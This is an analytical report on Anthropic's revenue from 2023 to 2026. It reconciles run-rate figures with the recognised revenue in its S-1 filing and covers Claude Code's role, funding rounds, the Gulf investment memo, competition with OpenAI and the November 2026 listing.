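# Anthropic's revenue growth, 2023 to 2026, and what it meant for the lab

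## How AI revenue is counted, and Anthropic's first sales, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic is the American developer of the Claude family of AI models. Former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 as a company devoted to AI safety, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. It earned its first revenue in 2023. Run-rate revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's rose from about $100 million around the end of 2023 to about $1 billion a year later, about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and about $81 billion on 31 October 2026. The company listed on the stock market in November 2026.

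For most of that time, outsiders knew the figures only from company announcements and leaks to reporters. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document containing accounts and risk warnings that a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue in those accounts was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. These figures are far smaller than the earlier ones, but both sets can be right because they measure different things.

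### Run rate, recognised revenue, gross and net

Recognised revenue is the sales a company books for a past period under accounting rules. If a customer uses $1,000 worth of Claude in March, Anthropic books $1,000 for March. Its revenue for the year is the sum of the twelve monthly totals.

Run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, scales up revenue from a short recent period to a full year. It is usually the past month's revenue times twelve, the definition given by Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo in *Anthropic’s Claude Drives Strong Revenue Growth While Powering ‘Manus’ Sensation*, an early 2025 article for the technology news site The Information. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, multiplies one month's subscription fees by 12, and adds the results, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, which took the formula from an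 amendment to the S-1. With $100 million of usage fees and $20 million of subscriptions, the run rate would be $1.3 billion plus $240 million, or $1.54 billion. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, and each period has exactly four weekends, while the number of weekend days in a calendar month varies.

Any such figure counts one unusual month twelve or thirteen times. Willison (2026), a programmer who collected Anthropic's run-rate statements on his blog, cites an anonymous report in Axios of a client that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month after failing to set usage limits. Multiplied by twelve, that spending would add $6 billion to the run rate. Anthropic also cautions that the run rate is neither accounting revenue nor a forecast, that no outsider has verified it, that holidays affect it, and that it can include fees from customers whom the company later finds to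 have broken its usage policies.

Some writers call the same figure annual *recurring* revenue, a software industry term that usually describes subscriptions that renew. Most of Anthropic's revenue instead comes from usage fees, and customers who pay by use can cut their spending the next day. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts usage fees at 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions at 21%.

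The remaining distinction is between gross and net reporting of sales through partners. Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company's marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20 (invented numbers). Under gross reporting, Anthropic books $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. Under net reporting, it books $80 of revenue. Profit is the same either way. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found in the S-1 that Anthropic reports these sales gross. This makes its revenue look larger, which matters most when comparing its sales with OpenAI's.

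Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, nearly twice the $4.585 billion in revenue it recognised for the year, but the two figures are consistent because revenue was growing quickly. Anthropic recognised $1.163 billion in the first half, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports another $1.382 billion in the third quarter. That leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter, an average of $680 million a month. A $9 billion run rate requires about $750 million a month, so December revenue had to be only about a tenth above the quarter's average. That would not be unusual, given that revenue had grown 48% from the third quarter to the fourth.

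The same check works at two other dates with both kinds of figure. Ehsan calculated the run rate for September 2026; the others come from the company or a leak.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Times four | Run rate at the quarter's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | $197 million | $788 million | about $1 billion |
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | $8.16 billion | about $9 billion |
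| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | about $71 billion |

In each row, the run rate is somewhat higher than the annualized quarterly revenue, as expected when sales rise during the quarter. This makes it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the run-rate figures, though it doesn't prove they are exact.

### The first products

Anthropic launched Claude in the first quarter of 2023 and sold it in three ways. Developers could buy access through the API, which lets other companies' software send text to Claude and get text back. They paid by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Businesses could also use the same models through Amazon's and Google's clouds, where the charge went on their existing cloud bill and they didn't need a new supplier contract. Individuals could subscribe to the Claude chat application, for $20 a month on the Pro plan.

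Anthropic at first promoted Claude for its ability to process long documents. Claude 2, its mid-2023 model, was pitched for summarising them and could take in up to 100,000 tokens at once, against about 8,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI startup Anthropic reportedly on track to deliver $850M* (2023). By March 2024 the pitch also covered price and programming ability. Claude 3 Opus, then the company's top model, cost $75 per million tokens of output, compared with $120 for GPT-4, and scored 84.9% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, against GPT-4's 67.0%. Sacra's *Anthropic at $316M ARR* listed both comparisons and treated Opus as a serious rival for business customers. The programming score was an early sign of where revenue would come from in 2025, once Anthropic had its own coding agent to sell.

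### From $100 million to $1 billion

Accounts of when Anthropic's run rate first reached $100 million differ by about a year. *Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026* (Walker, 2026), a short post for the share-register firm Carta, gives January 2023, which cannot be right. Anthropic said on 12 February 2026 that it had earned its first dollar less than three years earlier, so it had no revenue in January 2023. A $100 million run rate sustained through 2023 would also have brought in more than twice the $41 million the company booked that year.

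A better-founded date is September 2023. The Information reported in December 2023 that Anthropic had told some investors three months earlier that its annualized revenue was $100 million. Even this is hard to reconcile with the accounts. A rate of $100 million is $8.3 million a month, so September to December alone would have brought in about $33 million, leaving only $8 million for everything sold before. Sacra's outside estimate of a $22 million run rate in March 2023 would have produced about $11 million from March to August even without growth. Sales may have jumped at the end of the summer, or Anthropic may have been counting an unusually good month or contracts it had signed but not yet booked. Nobody has published the formula it used at the time.

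A chart from the investment site InterCapital, credited to Bloomberg, Anthropic and CNBC, puts the run rate at roughly $87 million in January 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic said its run rate, by then $14 billion, had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years, which implies no more than about $140 million in February 2024. Both figures fit the $41 million more easily. The safest estimate is that the run rate first reached $100 million around the turn of 2023 to 2024.

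The only figure for the middle of 2024 is another outside estimate, and it was probably too high. Sacra put the run rate at $316 million in March 2024, or about $26 million a month. Anthropic recognised $386 million for the whole year, including $197 million in the last quarter, so the first nine months brought in $189 million. At Sacra's rate, March to September alone would have brought in $184 million even without growth, leaving only $5 million for January and February.

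The $1 billion run rate for the end of 2024 comes from a person who had seen the numbers and leaked them to Osawa and colleagues. The figure holds up fairly well. Tenfold growth in a year is about 21% a month. If revenue grows at that pace during a quarter and totals $197 million, the last month brings in about $79 million, which is a run rate of roughly $940 million.

Anthropic's forecasts for 2024 turned out too low. In September 2023 it told investors to expect a run rate of $500 million by the end of 2024. By December the projection had passed $850 million, according to The Information, which cited two people with knowledge of the company's finances but could not explain the increase. Some people close to the company hoped for $1 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic forecasts more than $850m in annualized revenue rate by 2024-end* (2023) repeated the projection the next day, after SiliconANGLE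 had done so, but both reports relied on the same two people. The actual run rate was about double the September forecast and a little under 20% above the December one.

That holds only if the forecast is read as a run rate. SiliconANGLE reported it in a headline as $850 million of "annual revenue", and by that measure Anthropic brought in less than half the forecast. Nothing that leaked shows Anthropic promising investors $850 million of sales during 2024.

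### Who paid for the computing

Customers supplied a small part of Anthropic's money in 2023 and 2024. Google invested $300 million early in 2023. Later that year, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion. Amazon completed its $4 billion investment in March 2024 and pledged another $4 billion that November. Anthropic's recognised revenue for the two years totalled $427 million, about 7% of what the two companies pledged in late 2023 alone.

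Both investors also rent computing power to Anthropic and resell its models, so part of their money returns to them as cloud spending. Ehsan observes that this makes it hard to tell how much the cloud businesses would have grown without the investments. The investments gave Anthropic more computing power than its sales could have paid for, and its early revenue mattered mainly as evidence to investors that more would follow.

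### The case for a safety lab with products

From the start, Anthropic faced the question of why a company devoted to AI safety should sell AI at all. It gave much of its answer in the March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, and its founders have repeated the argument since.

The argument starts from the claim that safety researchers need frontier models, meaning models among the most capable in existence. On this view, the most serious dangers may appear only in very capable systems. Researchers cannot study competent deception, for example, in a model too weak to deceive its overseers competently. Some safety methods also depend on capable models, such as having one model criticise another's answers. The need for frontier models is the argument's most important premise and the most open to dispute. A critic can accept that some safety work needs them and still doubt that a safety lab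 must build them, if it could study other companies' models instead. The founders reply that outsiders see too little, because an API customer can question a finished model but cannot observe or change its training.

Frontier models need compute, the computing power used to train and run them. In the first quarter of 2025, two years after Claude's launch, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were still 251% of its revenue, according to Rijo.

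Anthropic needed more money for compute than philanthropy was likely to give. Its first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million from backers including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, both known for funding AI safety work. Amazon's first commitment was more than thirty times as large. Commercial investors put in such sums because they expect a company to have customers, so by the founders' argument the lab needs something to sell. The accounts for 2023 and 2024 support this indirectly, since product revenue paid for little of the compute, but the products helped attract the investors who did pay for it.

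The argument also rests on a premise about influence, which would hold even if the one about research failed. A lab with successful products can adopt safety practices that its rivals then feel pressure to copy, which Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top". Lawmakers are also more likely to listen to a company at the frontier than to a critic outside the industry. This part of the argument requires rivals to copy the safety practices as well as the products, which in 2023 was only a hope.

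Critics within the AI safety field objected at the time that another strong competitor would speed up the race. A better model from Anthropic would give OpenAI and Google a reason to release theirs sooner, test them for less time and raise more money for the next. Anthropic accepted that this danger was real. It wrote in the 2023 essay that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying Claude once the gap to publicly available systems had narrowed.

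The two sides disagreed mainly about what would have happened without Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google were already going as fast as they could, an extra competitor did little harm and a safety-minded one was a gain. But if they were responding to each other's releases, every strong new model shortened the time available for safety work. Anthropic's sales of $41 million in 2023 are unlikely to have worried its competitors, but a year after its first launch, some customers preferred its Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4. Holding a model back, as Anthropic did in 2022, also became more expensive as the strategy of selling models succeeded, because the lab relied on revenue, or investors' hopes of revenue, to pay for its research.

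## 2025: coding tools take the run rate from $1 billion to $9 billion

Anthropic's run rate grew about ninefold in 2025. The largest identified source of that growth was sales to programmers and to companies that build products for them.

Until the summer, the only public figures were leaks. Osawa and colleagues had reported $1.4 billion for early March, and Reuters' *Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualized revenue on business demand for AI* (2025) gave figures for the spring from people familiar with the matter. In early July, Palazzolo and Efrati's *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* (2025), also in The Information, reported that the run rate had passed $4 billion. The later figures come from Anthropic, which published one in its September funding announcement and gave another to Reuters for *Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in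 2026, sources say* (2025). The year-end figure is from a company post of April 2026, which Willison quoted on the forum Hacker News.

| Date | Run rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January 2025 | about $1 billion | leaks to The Information and Reuters, later confirmed by Anthropic |
| Early March | $1.4 billion | leak to The Information |
| End of March | $2 billion | leak to Reuters |
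| End of May | $3 billion | leak to Reuters |
| Start of July | over $4 billion | leak to The Information |
| August | over $5 billion | Anthropic |
| Mid-October | nearly $7 billion | Anthropic, to Reuters |
| End of December | about $9 billion | Anthropic |

The leaked run rates agree closely with the accounts that Anthropic filed in 2026. Dividing each run rate by twelve gives revenue of about $117 million for February, $167 million for March, $250 million for May and $333 million for June. If sales grew steadily through the missing months, January and April, revenue for the first half of the year comes to $1.17 billion, compared with $1.163 billion in the accounts.

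Anthropic booked $4.585 billion of revenue in 2025, beating its own projections, which were $2 billion in the base case and $4 billion in the optimistic case, according to Osawa and colleagues. Alex Clayton, a partner at the venture firm Meritech, which had not invested in Anthropic, told Reuters that his firm had studied the stock market listings of 200-odd software companies and that none had grown so fast. Anthropic went from a run rate of $1 billion to $2 billion in one quarter, while Snowflake, a data company, took six. Clayton cautioned that the comparison was inexact because Anthropic also sells chatbot subscriptions to consumers.

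### From a coding task to a bill

Because API customers pay by the token, a coding agent brings in far more money per task than a chat. Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug that keeps logging users out. The agent searches the codebase, opens the files that look relevant, edits them and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries again. Each step is a separate call to the model. The model keeps no memory between calls, so every call must include the instruction along with all the code and test results so far.

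Suppose the job takes 20 calls and each adds 5,000 tokens to the input. These numbers are invented, but not unusually high. The first call sends 5,000 tokens and the last sends 100,000, for a total of 1.05 million input tokens across all 20 calls. The model writes perhaps 10,000 tokens in total.

According to Sacra's *Anthropic's ChatGPT*, Opus still cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens in mid-2025. At those prices, the job would cost $15.75 for input and $0.75 for output, or $16.50 in total. Prompt caching, a discount on text the model has recently processed, would cut the total to about $4, because reused input cost a tenth of the normal price and storing text for reuse added a quarter to its normal price. On Sonnet 4, the mid-priced model, the job would cost about a fifth as much.

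A chat exchange with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens cost less than 5 cents on Opus. A programmer who gave the agent ten bugs to fix in a day spent $40, twice the monthly price of a Pro subscription. Sacra points out that revenue from usage can therefore grow quickly without many new users.

### Claude Code's share

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. By early August, Claude Code's run rate was nearly $400 million, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* (2025). Anthropic announced in September that the run rate was over $500 million and that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. One of Reuters' sources put the run rate at nearly $1 billion in mid-October.

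Claude Code's run-rate revenue reached $1 billion in November 2025. Anthropic announced this the following month when it bought Bun, the maker of a tool that Claude Code depends on to run JavaScript. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) put the figure at over $2.5 billion, more than double what it was at the start of the year.

Willison had suspected that a large part of the company's growth came from Claude Code. For 2025, these figures suggest a smaller part than the product's fame would suggest. If Claude Code's run rate more than doubled in early 2026 to reach $2.5 billion, it was at most about $1.25 billion at the start of that year, or 14% of Anthropic's total. Claude Code therefore explains at most about $1.25 billion of the $8 billion that the total gained during 2025. Its share was larger over the next six weeks, when Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $14 billion and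 Claude Code supplied about a quarter of the increase or more.

Even these shares are rough, because it is unclear which revenue Anthropic counts as Claude Code's. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic acquires Bun, the JavaScript runtime, to supercharge Claude Code* (2025) describes that revenue as a mix of subscriptions and API usage by large companies. A programmer who fixes the login bug on a pay-by-use account pays about $4, which Anthropic can easily attribute to Claude Code. Max subscribers pay $100 or $200 a month for Claude as a whole, including chat, and the same job adds nothing to their bill until they reach the plan's usage limit. Anthropic could credit all or part of that fee to Claude Code, and it has not announced its rule. By February 2026 more than half of Claude Code's revenue came from enterprise use, but that probably includes business subscriptions, which had quadrupled since the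 start of the year.

Another programmer might use Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, to fix the same bug with the same model. Cursor's maker then buys the tokens from Anthropic, which records the money as API sales rather than Claude Code revenue. The Claude Code figure therefore understates how much Anthropic earned from coding.

### API, subscriptions and business customers

The accounts divide revenue by how customers paid. In 2025, usage fees brought in $3.796 billion, or 83%, and subscriptions $789 million, or 17%, according to an article on the S-1 by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (2026) for Wallstreetcn. Sacra's *Anthropic's API Closing on OpenAI* gave a similar outside estimate during the year, putting the API's share at about 80% in March.

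Another 80% figure, which Reuters reported in October, is the approximate share of revenue that came from Anthropic's roughly 300,000 business customers. Businesses also buy subscriptions, through the Team and Enterprise plans, and individual developers can pay by use. The S-1 doesn't separate individual subscriptions from business ones, so it shows only that individual subscriptions brought in less than 17% of revenue. If business customers accounted for only 80%, some of the rest must have come from individuals paying by use, unless Reuters' source classified businesses and individuals differently.

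The general public mattered little on either measure. Reuters reported that the web analytics firm Similarweb estimated Claude's traffic in April 2025 at about 2% of ChatGPT's. Many of Anthropic's customers bought through cloud marketplaces instead of directly from the company. These sales made up about 47% of revenue in 2025, up from 32% the year before, GeekPark found.

### Selling to competitors

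VentureBeat's sources said that two customers, Cursor and Microsoft's coding assistant GitHub Copilot, accounted for about $1.2 billion of the run rate when it reached $4 billion, which is 30%. VentureBeat also wrote of "nearly a quarter", which seems to come from dividing the same $1.2 billion by the later total of $5 billion. With Claude Code's $400 million added, the three coding products supplied roughly a third to two-fifths of Anthropic's run rate that summer. Asplund's *Claude Code vs. Cursor* attributes part of the growth in API use to smaller coding services such as Bolt.new and Vercel's v0. Including them would raise the share.

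Such customers can leave easily, because a code editor can switch to another company's model without its users having to learn anything new. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which cost $10 per million output tokens, against $75 for Opus 4.1. GPT-5 also scored slightly higher (74.9% against 74.5%) on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix real problems from software projects. Sacra reported that Cursor and the toolmaker JetBrains both switched their default model from Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 at the launch.

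VentureBeat warned that customers might migrate quickly. The run rate still rose from over $5 billion in August to nearly $7 billion in October, so other growth more than made up for any customers who left. One explanation is that coding customers cared more about quality than price. Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical leaders at large companies and found that they upgraded to the newest models within weeks whatever the price, and that 66% upgraded with their existing supplier instead of switching. Menlo invests in Anthropic, however, so it has an interest in the results. Anthropic later became less dependent on any one buyer, and no customer brought in more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

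Claude Code made these relationships more awkward, because Cursor was paying Anthropic for tokens while Anthropic sold a rival product to the same programmers, with a flat monthly price as one option. Palazzolo and Efrati reported that Cursor was trying to rely less on Anthropic's models to improve its profit margins, and thought Cursor's success had almost certainly prompted Anthropic to push its own product. In the summer Cursor hired away Claude Code's leaders, including its head, Boris Cherny. Cherny soon returned to Anthropic, according to Drew's *How a Self-Taught Programmer Became the Father of Claude Code* (2026). Cursor kept looking for an alternative to Anthropic's models, and later built its Composer 2.5 model on an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

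GitHub Copilot posed a different problem because its owner, Microsoft, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and had reason to prefer OpenAI's models. Selling directly through Claude Code reduced Anthropic's reliance on both companies, but it also gave them a stronger reason to buy models elsewhere.

### The funding rounds and the Gulf memo

Revenue still didn't cover costs, so investors had to make up the difference. According to Sacra, Anthropic recognised $2.545 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure.

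In March 2025 Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion (TechBriefly, 2025). In September it raised $13 billion at $183 billion, in a round led by the investment firm ICONIQ. It had planned to raise only $3 billion, according to Muppidi's *Anthropic Revenue Pace Nears $5 Billion in Run-Up to Mega Round* (2025). The valuation tripled in six months, but the run rate grew faster, so the valuation fell from about 44 times the run rate in March to about 37 times in September.

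While Anthropic was arranging the September round, WIRED published a leaked Slack message in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar (*Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All*). Amodei had posted it on 20 July, according to Oladimeji (2025) in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*. In 2024, Anthropic had refused Saudi money, citing national security.

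Amodei argued that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without access to it Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier. Amodei conceded that the deals would probably enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside", in a passage that The American Bazaar quotes, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. To limit the harm, Anthropic would offer narrow, purely financial stakes that gave the investors no leverage over its technology, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*.

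After the leak, Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* accused Amodei of putting money before conscience, and Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an "ethical reversal", which it was, at least partly. Anthropic did not say whether it had changed its mind about Saudi Arabia, but told WIRED that it believed in sharing the benefits of AI with the Middle East and other regions, within its usage policy.

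The memo extends the founders' case for selling products to taking investment. If a safety lab has to stay at the frontier, turning down a large investor harms safety. But this reasoning excludes hardly anyone, since any sufficiently rich investor helps a lab stay at the frontier. Limiting investors to a purely financial stake is also only partial protection, because investors without a vote can still gain influence if the company expects to need more money from them.

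It is also unclear whether Anthropic needed Gulf money in 2025. Investors were already offering more than it had asked for, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund was one of about twenty significant investors that Anthropic named in September. Anthropic did not give the size of the fund's stake. Amodei's argument depends more on the far larger sums that Anthropic expected to need later. In February 2026, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, co-led Anthropic's next round, which raised $30 billion.

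## 2026: Anthropic passes OpenAI and goes public

Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026, from about $9 billion to about $81 billion, and overtook OpenAI's in the spring. The S-1 and its amendments contain accounts for the first three quarters, so the figures for 2026 depend far less on leaks than those for earlier years.

| Period in 2026 | Recognised revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result | Run rate |
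|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | 132% | loss of $1.67 billion | $14 billion (February) |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | 144% | profit of $974 million | $30 billion (early April), $47 billion (May) |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | 47% | loss of $567 million | $65 billion (end of July), about $71 billion (end of September) |
| October | | | | about $81 billion (end of October) |

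Willison records that Anthropic itself announced the February, April and May run rates. The company published October's in an S-1 amendment. July's run rate of $65 billion is also consistent with the third-quarter accounts.

### Slower growth and an operating loss

Growth of 47% in a quarter is very fast, but it was a third of the previous quarter's rate. Growth rates tend to fall as a company gets bigger, but the increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

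Lower prices explain a little of the slowdown. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Adding that sum back would raise growth only to 52%, so customers' use of Claude must also have grown more slowly. Based on run rates, most of the slowdown came in August and September. The run rate rose about 9% over those two months, then 14% in October alone.

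OpenAI was recovering in the same months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Competition is therefore a likely cause of Anthropic's slowdown, although the accounts don't show how many customers switched.

The second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one of the past seven. Anthropic then made a loss, for which Rijo quotes two main reasons from the amended S-1. The company bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than capacity booked years ahead, and it took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches its employees' charitable donations.

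Anthropic would have broken even if the short-term compute had cost 11% less, and would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion without the donation charge. Adjusted operating profit, which excludes the donation charge and share-based pay, better shows how compute affected the business. It rose slightly, to $2.46 billion, but fell from 19% of revenue to 15%, largely because of the short-term compute.

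Over a longer period, compute costs have fallen considerably relative to sales. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, up from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025.

### Why the net loss was $104 billion

AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2 billion. Its operations lost only $1.26 billion. Most of the rest was a $94 billion accounting charge, mainly on convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

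A rising valuation can produce an enormous loss on paper. Suppose an investor lends Anthropic $1 billion through a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, worth $1 billion at the time. If Anthropic's valuation then quadruples, the shares are worth $4 billion, and so is the note. Anthropic has to record the $3 billion increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. The cost to existing shareholders is real, since the lender receives $4 billion of shares for $1 billion of cash. In the first half of the year, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, while its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

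### Who pays

In the twelve months to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 passed $1 million, and about 250 passed $10 million.

Much of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had. Rijo puts its net revenue retention at about 900%. This measure usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what it paid a year earlier. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about 12 times what it was a year earlier, so on the usual definition, roughly three quarters of that revenue came from customers it already had back then.

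Anthropic still depends heavily on a few customers. The five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months, or about $8.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Nearly half of revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic for users. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, described the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

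Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months of sales, which Anthropic would have lost if it had enforced its policies more strictly.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

OpenAI began with a large lead. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its annualized revenue had been $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic's year-end run rates were about a twentieth, a sixth and a little under half of those figures. In December 2025 Dario Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic could well pass OpenAI within a year, and it did so about four months later.

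| Quarter | Anthropic's recognised revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | about $3.8 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | about $5.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |

OpenAI is privately held, so its column relies on figures it gave investors and figures they leaked. The first two entries were calculated backwards from growth rates in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

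Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. In February, Anthropic's annual run rate was $14 billion, while OpenAI was earning roughly $23 billion a year. By 6 April, Anthropic's run rate had passed $30 billion, while OpenAI's second-quarter revenue works out to about $27 billion a year.

Part of Anthropic's lead comes from gross reporting, because OpenAI counts only its own share of sales in some partner channels, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) points out. If the clouds keep 20% of marketplace sales (an invented share) and these sales make up 47% of Anthropic's revenue, as they did in 2025, net reporting would reduce its third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to $15.4 billion. The clouds would have to keep 87% of every marketplace sale to bring it down to OpenAI's $10 billion, which is not believable, so gross reporting can't explain the whole third-quarter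 lead. The date of the crossing is less certain, because the same 20% share would cut April's $30 billion to about $27 billion, almost exactly OpenAI's level.

The two companies may also calculate run rate differently. OpenAI combines recent subscription revenue with a projection of a year's usage, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), though the company declined to explain its method to Fortune. OpenAI's run rate at the end of September was about $50 billion, 25% more than four times its third-quarter revenue. For Anthropic, the difference was only 5%. OpenAI may have grown quickly late in the quarter, after it released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, or its projection may assume further growth in usage. Anthropic led by $21 billion when measured by run rate and by $28 billion when measured by four times third-quarter revenue.

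The lead has probably widened since. OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below its internal target, according to anonymous Wall Street Journal sources cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The sources blamed this at least partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion a month earlier.

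Anthropic also earns a larger share of its revenue from businesses than OpenAI does. InterCapital estimates that businesses supplied about 85% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's revenue was split about evenly between businesses and consumers by the third quarter, after its business revenue doubled in three months and its consumer revenue grew 20%. Those growth rates imply that businesses had supplied only about 37% of OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter. If Anthropic's share stayed the same in the third quarter, it sold about $14 billion to businesses, nearly three times as much as OpenAI, while OpenAI sold about twice as much to consumers as Anthropic.

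Most ChatGPT users don't pay. Of its 1.2 billion weekly users in October, nearly 100 million had a paid plan. OpenAI's consumer revenue, including advertising, comes to about $4 per weekly user per quarter. Free conversations also use compute, which probably helps explain why OpenAI loses so much more money than Anthropic. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, but shrank relative to revenue. Landymore reports a third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion, which may include costs that the adjusted figure omits. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

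### Two funding rounds and a listing

Investors valued Anthropic on the growth they expected. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. In May it announced that it had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, in a round led by Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. The round put Anthropic's valuation above OpenAI's. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, $15 billion of the May money was investment that large cloud companies had already promised, including $5 billion from Amazon.

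Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 on 1 June. OpenAI did the same a week later but has since put off its listing until 2027. Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it and some existing shareholders eventually sold 980 million at $83. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, puts the total at $81 billion, above the previous record of about $75 billion, set by SpaceX in June.

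The shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Forlini reports that by 4 December they had risen to about $120, 45% above the offer price.

| Date | Valuation | Run rate | Valuation divided by run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
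| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| November 2026, at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 18.5 |

The November valuation is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares that people have a right to receive but don't yet own. Ehsan calculated a value of about $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, counting only existing shares. Valuations from funding rounds normally include the extra shares, so the larger figure is the better one to compare with them.

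The ratio had already fallen from 44 in March 2025 to 37 that September. It fell further because Anthropic's sales grew faster than its valuation. Investors were paying less for each dollar of current sales, as one would expect if they thought the fastest growth was ending. The shares may still have been expensive. In summer 2026, PitchBook's Rolfes estimated that even the $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% of it left after the direct costs of serving customers (PitchBook, 2026). That revenue would be four to six times the October run rate.

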